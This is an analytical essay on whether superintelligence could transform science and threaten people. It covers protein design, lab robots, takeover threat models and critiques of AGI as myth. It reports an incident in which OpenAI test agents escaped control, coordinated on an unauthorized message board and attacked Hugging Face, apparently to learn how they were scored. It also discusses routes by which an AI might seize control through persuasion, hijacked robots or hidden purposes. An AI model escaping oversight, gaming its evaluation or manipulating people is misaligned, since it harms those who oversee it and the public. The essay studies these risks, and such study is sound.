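A real AI system would have far more to go on than an apple, as titotal says. It could read nearly everything that scientists have published, so the more important question is how much it could discover by thinking about what it had read. Kevin Kelly argues in *Thinkism* (2008) that it couldn't discover very much. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that thinking about a problem cleverly enough will solve it. He grants that people can probably build machines more intelligent than themselves. But if one appeared on February 12, 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, Kelly thinks not much would happen the next day.

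Kelly argues against a scenario he quotes from believers in the singularity, in which an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, works out within hours how to design proteins, and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which can build better machines.

He objects that the facts such an AI would need are often still unknown. Nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the published literature, because the necessary experiments haven't been done. He also objects that experiments on living things take days, months or years, and that greater intelligence doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but someone has to check the simulation against real cells, and those checks take as long as any other experiment on living cells.

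The objection about time is the stronger one. If a project needs twelve experiments in a row and each takes three months, it will take three years even if the researcher needs no time to think. But a better researcher might choose experiments well enough to need only four, and finish in one year. Someone with more staff could also try several approaches at once. Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly. He is right that it wouldn't cure ageing in a week. But he also tells readers that they can "relax", which would follow only if the speed-up were small, and he doesn't estimate how large it would be.

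He exaggerates when he says that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider. Scientists regularly miss things already in their own journals. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but it took about 25 years for anyone to realize that it could be used to edit genes.

### Amodei's compressed century

The CRISPR example is from Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. Economists ask how much an air force gains from another pilot if it has run out of planes. Amodei thinks we should ask the same about intelligence,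 and he lists five things that can limit its value:

- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* Some systems are chaotic, so small errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise buy only ten more days.
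- *Constraints from people.* Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expects some of these limits to loosen over time, because an intelligent system could invent better ways to experiment. It might develop a test on cells in a dish to replace one on animals, or help build a larger particle collider.

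He forecasts that such an AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. Most of them are tools, such as CRISPR and better microscopes. The same people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come years earlier, and many don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. But he is very skeptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to be done one after another and some of them will fail.

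Amodei, who is about as optimistic as anyone in the industry, doesn't think reasoning can replace experiment. He expects AI to direct experiments by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do.

The forecast is a guess, as he says, and his company would profit if it came true. His evidence is also weaker than it looks. People who make one great discovery tend to get more money and better students afterwards, so their later discoveries don't reflect skill alone. And CRISPR looks like an obvious missed opportunity only because it worked. There may have been a hundred other odd facts about bacteria in the 1980s that looked just as promising but would have led nowhere, and researchers would have needed experiments to tell the difference.

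Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, raised a different doubt in 2025. He argues that science needs a B student who notices what everyone else has missed and is willing to doubt the textbook, rather than an A+ student who can answer every question. He suggests testing a model on a recent discovery that it can't have read about. Epoch AI's test of whether agents could reinvent a training method was similar, and the agents did badly. But the AI proofs of 2026 included ideas that mathematicians had not thought of, so a lack of originality can't be the whole explanation. It may matter more that a mathematician can check whether an original idea works without a physical experiment.

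### Designing proteins

Proteins, the molecules that carry out many of the functions of living cells, are a good test case from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. Predicting it was once so hard that researchers could spend years measuring the shape of a single protein.

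The version of AlphaFold that made it famous learned from about 170,000 protein structures that people had measured over half a century, mostly by firing X-rays at crystals. Amodei notes that it did much better than decades of careful physical modelling. The physical models came closest to working out a protein's shape from first principles, so the fact that a system trained on measurements outperformed them is evidence against the strong claim for pure reasoning. But with those measurements, AlphaFold could predict the shapes of millions of proteins that nobody had measured.

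In November 2026, OpenAI tested whether a general language model could design new proteins. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes experiments in which GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins, some of them involved in cancer and immune disease. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) gives the steps:

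1. GPT-6.2 received the structure of each target, with the place to attach marked.
2. It wrote code that generated shapes for the new proteins.
3. A specialized model, SolubleMPNN, proposed amino acid sequences that might fold into those shapes.
4. Other specialized models helped to choose the most promising candidates.
5. OpenAI's research partner Onava tested 322 of them in the laboratory.

Of these, 35 (10.9 percent) bound to their targets. One target accounted for 18 of the successes and another for only one. OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier study with a specialized model reported higher rates, though rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the candidates and what they count as binding.

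A model might also do well by remembering proteins from its training data. To test this, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 three unpublished protein shapes and asked for sequences to match. Of 107 results, 14 bound their targets. For one shape, the model proposed two sequences that differed in 44 places, and both showed signs of binding, which makes simple copying unlikely. But HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026) reports that OpenAI hasn't disclosed its biology training data, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the model is remembering proteins or understands how they work.

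*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a larger test, which Anthropic had published in August. Two Claude models designed proteins for 16 targets in sessions of 24 to 48 hours. Staff chose the targets, wrote a 16,000-word guide and paid for the computing, but they made no design decisions. Claude studied the targets, installed specialized design programs, and ranked 30 designs per target in each session. Two outside laboratories then made and measured the proteins without knowing how Claude had ranked them. One target clumped together and gave no usable results. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 bound, or 27 percent.

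For one target, 9 of 245 designs had bound in a recent open competition, while 28 of Claude's 90 designs did. Claude's best design also bound more tightly than the competition winner, occupying half of the target at less than a tenth of the concentration.

Higher success rates greatly reduce laboratory work. *Latent-X* (2025), a company's paper on a rival design model, reports that traditional searches through random compounds succeed less than 1 percent of the time. If each candidate has an independent chance h of binding, the chance that at least one of n candidates binds is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. To be 95 percent sure of at least one success, a laboratory would have to test about 300 candidates at a success rate of 1 percent, 26 at 11 percent and 10 at 27 percent. These numbers are not exact because real targets differ too much, and for one of Claude's targets no design bound. Shanehsazzadeh notes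 that early projects of this kind tested 10,000 to 100,000 designs.

But researchers still had to test the designs in a laboratory to find out which worked. All 322 of OpenAI's candidates had looked promising in computer predictions, and 287 failed. Even of the designs Claude ranked first for their targets, only 49 percent bound. A protein that binds may still fail as a medicine, because it can attach to its target without changing what the target does, or attach to other things as well. Showing that it is safe also requires giving it to people.

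Part of the scenario that Kelly quoted has therefore come true. An AI can design proteins in a day or two and have laboratories make them. But the laboratories then report which proteins stuck to their targets, and most did not.

### Robots at the bench

If experiments are unavoidable, an AI might at least run them without waiting for people. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next ones. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making a test protein had fallen by 40 percent.

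GPT-5 was useful here because it could test so many experimental conditions, which is nearly the opposite of replacing experiment with thought. The problem also suited a robot because each reaction takes only hours, no cells have to grow, and a machine can easily measure how much protein is produced. The same laboratory couldn't have done six rounds of a five-year drug trial any faster than people can. Automation saves the time people spend moving liquids and the time lost over weekends, but it doesn't speed up a chemical reaction or a patient's response to a drug.

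### Where calculation is enough

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026 needed no laboratory, because a computer could check every line. Mathematical claims are true or false according to rules that are fully written down, and so are claims about board games and in much of theoretical computer science. A program meant to sort a list faster is nearly as easy to test, because it can be tested on the machine where it will run.

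In parts of physics, once researchers have a theory, they can work out what it predicts by calculation alone. A proof checker could confirm that they made no mistakes, but not that the theory describes the real world. An AI might therefore make rapid progress on what existing theories imply, then have to wait years for an instrument that can be used to test which theory is right.

Simulation lets people calculate the answers to some questions they would otherwise settle by experiment. It works best when scientists know the rules and the starting conditions. Engineers sent a spacecraft to Pluto without any practice flights because they knew the laws of motion and had measured where the planets were. When the United States ended explosive nuclear testing in 1992, it turned to simulations to check its stockpile, but it could compare the results with data from more than a thousand earlier explosions.

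Knowing the rules isn't always enough, however. Quantum mechanics governs all of chemistry, but an exact description of n interacting particles that can each be in two states generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 50 particles that is about 10¹⁵ numbers, and for 300 more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Quantum computers may eventually get around this for some problems. Until then, chemists use approximations and check them against experiments. A superintelligence might well invent better approximations, but it would have to check them too.

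Most simulations in biology use patterns learned from measurements rather than starting from the laws of physics. *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes Geneformer, a model trained on data about gene activity in human cells. Researchers used it to simulate deleting genes and identified possible targets for treating a heart muscle disease, which experiments later supported. The simulations saved them from deleting a great many genes in real cells, though they still had to test the best candidates.

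Anthropic's protein study gives a rough idea of how far to trust such predictions. Before the campaigns began, it tested scoring programs on 3,532 existing designs, 391 of which were known to bind. A program that ranked every binder above every failure would score 1, and one that ranked them at random would score roughly 0.11. The best combination of programs scored 0.66, which is good enough to decide what to test first but not to skip the test. In 2025 OpenAI made a similar point about its own earlier protein model, writing that computer-only tests are often of limited value because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

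Ageing is probably the hardest case, because the most direct test of a drug against it is to wait and see whether people live longer. Amodei suggests that the most important thing missing may be a reliable early sign of ageing that researchers could measure within months. An AI might find one without a new forty-year study, by analysing stored blood samples from people whose lifespans are already known. But that would show only that the sign predicts lifespan in untreated people. A drug could improve the sign without lengthening anyone's life, and finding out would take a long trial.

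## Can an AI without a body threaten people?

Outside laboratories made and tested the proteins that Claude designed in 2026, so Claude needed no hands of its own. People who fear superintelligence expect the same to hold for work that nobody would knowingly agree to do. They claim that a mind without a body can still act powerfully on the world. The argument, drawn from Bostrom and from Yudkowsky and Soares, has five steps:

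1. An AI connected to the internet can exchange information with nearly everything else connected to it.
2. That includes computers, bank accounts and people.
3. People and machines do physical work, and information can get them to do it, whether as a command, a payment, a request or a lie.
4. So an AI can get physical work done without a body.
5. So if a superintelligence had goals that conflicted with people's, its lack of hands would not protect them.

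The first four steps are hard to deny. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that crime bosses have run their organizations from prison. They also mention a language model that unintentionally drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that didn't exist.

The fifth step needs more support. Nobody had a reason to refuse to attend a parade. A crime boss usually builds an organization before going to prison, and its members know that other members will reward or punish them. An AI would have to start with strangers and, like Vinge's imaginary prisoner, would achieve nothing unless they took its advice.

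Bostrom argues that an AI could make up for lacking a body with its abilities. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. None of them requires a body. But Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, so a machine that was merely better at persuasion than any one person would not qualify. KIT's *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument, includes the premise that a superintelligence would have "the cognitive and physical means" to control any resource on Earth, which already assumes that lacking a body is no obstacle.

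The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence would bring a matching gain in power. Brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, but no earlier animal gained anything like human power. A superintelligence might therefore be to people what an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not correspondingly more powerful. This is a fair objection to assuming that power simply rises with intelligence. But an elephant can't get mice to follow instructions, whereas an AI starts out with human languages and a world full of equipment that responds to typed commands.

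How much protection people get from an AI's lack of a body depends on the kind of harm:

- To do damage inside computer systems, an AI needs chips, electricity and a network connection.
- To do damage through people and connected equipment, it also needs the use of somebody else's hands or machines.
- To survive without humans, it needs machines that can do everything people now do to keep its chips running.

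### The objection from dependence

The most direct objection is that an AI needs people too much to get rid of them. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), observe that species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. They argue that AI does none of these, because people supply its energy, materials and chips, it can't physically hunt anyone, and the people who build data centers determine its effect on the climate.

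They write that an AI could regard people as unnecessary only if mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data center construction and cable-laying were all fully automated. That would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step. Until then, a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve humanity, which is as important to it as oxygen-producing plants are to people.

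The comparison with plants is less reassuring than Richards and colleagues intend. People depend on plants for oxygen and still clear forests for farmland. Dependence gives a system that values its own survival a reason to keep enough people alive and working, but no reason to obey them or to keep all eight billion alive. Richards and colleagues also mention that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian probably helped cause a mass extinction that wiped out three-quarters of all species. They use this to show that intelligence doesn't decide which species survive, but it also shows that something without hands or intentions can be extremely destructive.

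These critics anticipate the reply that an AI could manipulate people into building power plants or using weapons for it. They propose training people and developing software to counter manipulation, as companies already do against fraudulent emails. This would help, though such training has made email fraud less successful but has not ended it.

The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, took a different approach in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The team ignored whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, explains the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread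 out. It examined three:

- *Nuclear war.* Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors.
- *Pandemics.* A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought extinction plausible here, but only if the AI could also reach the communities that isolated themselves.
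- *Climate change.* People could survive ordinary warming by moving, if necessary to the poles. Much more potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but only if industry produced them in enormous quantities.

Vermeer concludes that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to aim for extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, and get people's help while hiding its purpose for long enough. It would also have to keep operating without people to maintain it, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps by accident.

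The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the RAND team had set too high a threshold, because conquerors seldom kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that took control this way could then do whatever it liked, at any speed.

Controlling people is indeed much easier than exterminating them. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could bomb another city the next day. The example therefore depends on physical force, which an AI without a body would first have to acquire.

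### Damage inside computers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes the reports that OpenAI and two outside research firms published the following month. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated there, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

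The agents didn't need a robot to break in, and they weren't superintelligent. They depended on people for chips and electricity, but OpenAI was already supplying both, so that dependence didn't prevent the break-in. For harm of this kind, people can now support the argument from information channels with a real case instead of thought experiments.

Damage that starts inside computers can spread to the physical world. In 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry locked computers in English hospitals, which had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The program had no intelligence, but it caused physical harm because hospitals need working computers to treat patients.

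There is still a big difference between breaking into a company and taking over a country. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), existing systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods and resisting shutdown, among other things. But Axios adds that some recent agents have behaved like the rogue AI that people fear.

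### Damage through people and machines

An AI without a body can try to persuade people to do physical work for it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive AI is in four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

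The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, and the debaters moved them by 8. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This didn't significantly improve their results. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI's average.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it replied almost instantly with about 300 words and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. With the restriction it made about 12 and did exactly as well as the debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. So the AI's advantage came mainly from the speed it has as software and didn't depend on any deep insight into the people it was talking to.

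Changing someone's opinion does not mean they will act on it. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI competed against canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

The effects mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted people again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, people who had talked to the AI about the charity were no more generous than anyone else. This matters a lot for an AI that needs lasting loyalty, but less for one that needs someone to do a single job.

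The donations are also weak evidence about whether people would agree to dangerous requests. Giving a few pence to a famous charity is easy and respectable, and the participants had volunteered for a paid study. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even a very persuasive AI may be unable to reach its intended audience, because many platforms check who their users are.

Every additional helper is also a risk to the plan. Suppose each helper has a 5 percent chance of becoming suspicious and reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is then about 60 percent with 10 helpers (0.95¹⁰) and 0.6 percent with 100. Large plans may still succeed, because people are less likely to report a job that looks ordinary. But an AI's need for human helpers can protect people even when each helper is easy to fool.

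*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) describes the world's millions of robots, drones and self-driving vehicles as the potential "arms and legs" of an AI brain. It warns that a hostile state or a rogue AI could take control of many of them at once through a shared weakness in their software. It recommends that manufacturers make robots secure from the start and build them for particular jobs instead of giving every robot general abilities, because a hijacked delivery drone can still do only what a delivery drone can do.

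The physical means for this level of harm therefore already exist, though other people own them. The amount of harm depends heavily on what people have connected to the internet and what they let software do without asking. Even a fairly stupid AI could be very dangerous if the most destructive equipment is online. Keeping that equipment offline might limit how much more dangerous a much cleverer AI would be.

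### Surviving without humans

Richards's list of industries and RAND's fourth requirement both describe an AI that no longer needs people. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra defined this idea more exactly. She called an AI population *self-sufficient* if the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips it runs on and the machines that make and power those chips.

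This is a very demanding standard. At first the AIs could fit more copies onto existing chips by improving their software. Eventually they would have to dig up quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up buildings and power stations for the chips. Throughout, they would have to repair whatever broke. Cotra says AI clearly can't do this today, but thinks a self-sufficient population will more likely than not exist within ten years.

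Cotra and Lee debate that forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written a lot about robots, gives it less than a 10 percent chance of coming true within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

They disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra, Yudkowsky and Soares think it is mostly software, in which case better AI could quickly make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands, and he is even more concerned about repairs. A robot that impresses people in a demonstration isn't much use to an employer if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out.

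Repairs matter even more to an AI population without people to help it. Suppose that building a robot takes 1,200 hours of robot labor, including its share of the mining, transport and power generation. If robots last 1,000 hours, the population shrinks however intelligent it is. If they last 10,000 hours, each robot can replace itself and have 8,800 hours left for maintaining the chips and expanding. An AI could improve these numbers by designing a better robot, but it would need people or working robots to build the first ones.

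The number of robots needed is another obstacle. Cotra estimates that manufacturers make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and 100 million after a little over thirteen. Lee suggests that replacing human labor would take 100 million to a billion. On these assumptions, Cotra's date is possible only if production grows faster or other machines do much of the work. Cotra also thinks AIs might skip robots and invent tiny machines based on biology, though this would require a lot of new science.

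Lee's other argument is about workers' tacit knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories working again. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

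Her reply is convincing for chip factories, where demand is enormous, but less so for the thousands of less profitable jobs on which those factories depend. Lee's examples include climbing telephone poles and moving through crawl spaces to connect cables. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of such work and pay a person to do the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. The remaining work may be a small part of the wage bill, but the job could not be finished without people to do it.

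Neither forecast has much data behind it. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that almost nobody is trying to estimate how long a highly capable AI would need to develop particular technologies in the real world. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and count the people it needs. She guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and thinks thousands might eventually be enough. Lee thinks it would take far more than thousands because the work is spread all over the world.

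### Can an AI wait, or pay?

*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* (2026) argues that an AI that harms the people who maintain it undermines its own survival. A common reply is that this dependence only delays the AI. The Existential Risk Observatory says that an AI in control would have billions of years to carry out its plans and could hire people for any work it needed.

Waiting would be easy for an AI that had already taken control, but risky for one that hadn't. Companies regularly retrain and replace their models, so an AI with hostile goals might not last until the robots arrived, though its successors could have the same goals. Researchers would also have more time to find out what it was trying to do.

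On the other hand, the AI wouldn't have to do anything to end its dependence, because people are already working on that for their own reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to put AI in charge of robots voluntarily. This weakens the hope that people will step in at each stage of automation. Replacing a factory's last night shift looks like an ordinary business decision, and stopping it would cost somebody money. Cotra expects a period in which nobody can tell whether the few remaining human workers are still needed.

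Paying people would work well as long as there was an economy. An AI with money could employ electricians and miners as any company does. But these workers would need food, somewhere to live and a currency that other people accepted. If the AI destroyed society, its money would be worthless. An AI can therefore pay for a great deal of physical work, including harmful work, but payment can't keep the AI running through the collapse that RAND's fourth requirement describes.

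An AI that relied on payment would have a reason to keep most of the economy going, but it could still control that economy. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought expects rapid industrial expansion to begin with AI directing human workers, and fully autonomous factories to come later. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes that people wouldn't put up with it.

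### If independence is far off

If Lee is right that AI will need people for another 50 years, an AI is much less likely to deliberately drive humans extinct, because it would destroy its own support before it could finish. Several other catastrophes would remain possible.

Attacks on computer systems don't require independence, and the break-in at Hugging Face has already happened. A larger attack could cut off hospitals, banks or electricity long enough to kill many people.

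Mass killing with weapons also remains possible. RAND thought a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but it would still be one of the worst events in history. Dependence deters only a system that cares about its own survival and understands what it depends on. Richards and colleagues warn that a flawed AI connected to nuclear weapons could kill millions, and say this is more likely with a stupid system than with a superintelligent one. Dependence also does not deter a person who uses AI as a weapon, since that person supplies the intentions and can do the physical work.

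The remaining danger is that people lose control while staying alive and at work. Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly take over the world and hold on to it while depending on people for important physical tasks. Human rulers have always depended on others to grow their food and fight for them. Their subjects could often have brought them down by refusing to work, but only if enough refused at once. People who maintain power stations and chip factories would have the same kind of power over an AI. To use it, they would have to know that something was wrong, agree on what to do, and be willing to live without whatever the AI was running.

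## Is the idea a Silicon Valley myth?

Many critics of superintelligence hardly mention chips, proteins or robots. They write about the people who believe in it, and they call the belief a myth. The word has at least three meanings, and a critic needs different evidence for each:

- *A false belief.* The critic has to show that some claim is wrong, for example with a measurement or by finding a flaw in an argument.
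- *A faith held without evidence.* The critic has to show that believers have no good evidence, or that no evidence would change their minds.
- *A story that serves its tellers.* The critic has to show that the tellers gain from the story, and that it spreads because they do.

Proving that people believe in superintelligence out of greed or faith would not settle whether anyone can build it. A drug company profits by saying that its drug works, and the drug may well work. Similarly, a horse may win even if a gambler backed it because of a dream.

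### Information without a body

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles wrote the best-known history of the idea that a mind is information, *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). She was reacting to a scene in Moravec's *Mind Children* in which a robot surgeon copies a person's brain into a computer layer by layer, destroying the brain as it goes. Hayles wanted to know how educated people had come to find this plausible. Much of her answer concerns the Macy conferences of 1946 to 1953, where mathematicians, engineers and biologists developed *cybernetics*, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

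In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon had defined information by probability alone. If a source sends its possible messages with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average number of bits per message is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Shannon's formula assigns 1 bit of information to a fair coin toss, whatever the toss decides. It leaves out what a message means and how it is sent. The British physicist Donald MacKay wanted to measure information by the change it causes in the person who receives it, but engineers could use Shannon's formula without having to measure that change. Hayles argues that people then forgot that leaving out the receiver was a choice, and began to think of information as something that could exist apart from any body.

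Hayles's history makes it less obvious that intelligence belongs to a program and needs no body, but it doesn't refute either claim. She insists that information always needs some medium, and Tegmark and most other defenders of substrate independence would agree. Engineers kept Shannon's definition partly because it helped them build networks that carry the same message through copper, glass and air.

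Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped pioneer virtual reality, attacked the same outlook in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He called it "cybernetic totalism", the belief that patterns of information are the best way to understand everything, including people, and that computers will soon overtake us. Much of his complaint is about what this belief does to culture, but he also made a technical argument against the claim that software can improve itself greatly. He argued that while hardware was getting exponentially faster, large programs were getting slower, more bloated and no more reliable. This described the software of 2000 well. It fits neural networks less well, because nobody writes their behaviour line by line, and the computing they need for a given level of performance has been falling every year.

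### Salvation and conspiracy

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traces the religious version of the charge back to the Middle Ages. He describes monks who thought the practical arts could help restore the perfection Adam had lost, and he treats AI as a late form of the same hope, in which the mind escapes mortal flesh. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compares the writings of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, the present world is badly flawed, a new one is coming, and people will enter it in better bodies.

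The resemblance to religion is close where Moravec and Kurzweil write about uploading people. It is much weaker for Good, whose argument about machines designing machines does not involve eternal life. Neither Noble nor Geraci tries to disprove any of the seven claims that make up the idea of superintelligence as pure software.

A more recent article, *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), compares the idea of AGI to a conspiracy theory. Heaven writes that a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything is a dream rather than a technology. Jeremy Cohen, an anthropologist of religion quoted in the article, finds magical thinking in the popular picture of AGI (HOLO, *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue*, 2025). Heaven also reports that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, is said to have led colleagues in chants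 of "Feel the AGI!" (reprinted in Mind Matters).

People who chant at meetings may have stopped asking hard questions, but their chanting isn't evidence about what a computer can do. The philosopher Shannon Vallor comes closer to an argument in *Are you feeling it?*, a repost of Heaven's article. She points out that computers and the internet already existed when people were told that they were the future, while AGI doesn't. That is a good reason not to treat AGI as a product, but it isn't much of a reason to think that nobody will build it, because no technology exists before somebody builds it.

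### Kelly's five assumptions

Kevin Kelly, who coined "thinkism", makes a more detailed case in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his website The Technium. He lists five assumptions behind the expectation of a superhuman AI and answers each with a counterclaim:

| Assumption | Kelly's counterclaim | Which of the seven claims it opposes |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning | None directly |
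| AI will become a general-purpose intelligence like ours | Human minds aren't general-purpose, and AIs won't be either | None directly |
| People can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the emulation of human thought in other materials | The same intelligence can run on different materials |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite | Hardware and energy set no ceiling near the human level |
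| An exploding superintelligence can solve most problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress | Reasoning can largely replace experiment, and software can improve itself greatly without new hardware |

Kelly calls the belief a myth because he finds no evidence for its five assumptions, so by "myth" he mainly means a faith. He ends by admitting that he could be wrong and that the probability of a singularity is greater than zero.

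To show that intelligence has many dimensions, he asks the reader to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, which nobody can do. He adds that a squirrel remembers where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could. But one athlete can beat another in all ten events of a decathlon even if running and throwing have no common scale. Likewise, an intellect that greatly exceeds people in nearly every field would be superior to them even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale.

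Kelly would answer that this can't happen, because an all-purpose machine always performs worse than specialized ones. He notes that, two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. The comparison is less convincing for software. GPT-6.2 could write code and call on specialized models when it designed proteins, whereas a crane can't turn into a sewing machine.

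He observes that temperature, space and speed are all finite, and asks why human intelligence couldn't be the maximum. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and fellow skeptic, answers this in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*. Before the industrial age, a cheetah might have looked like the fastest thing possible. Motorcycles are faster, but evolution had no direct path to them. There may be a limit to intelligence too, but it needn't be anywhere near the human level.

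Kelly also found no evidence in 2017 that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil told him that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computing, so the levels arrive at a steady pace. Dettmers says something similar. METR's time horizons have since grown exponentially, but they measure the length of tasks rather than intelligence, so Kelly could still question whether intelligence is growing exponentially.

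### Capitalism, eugenics and power

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) argues that people who fear superintelligence see their own behavior in it. He starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that has to pick strawberries and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang says that companies already behave this way, pursuing one goal regardless of the harm to everyone else. In his view, technology executives imagined a ruthless machine because they couldn't imagine an end to capitalism. The essay is mostly about capitalism and doesn't address any of the seven claims.

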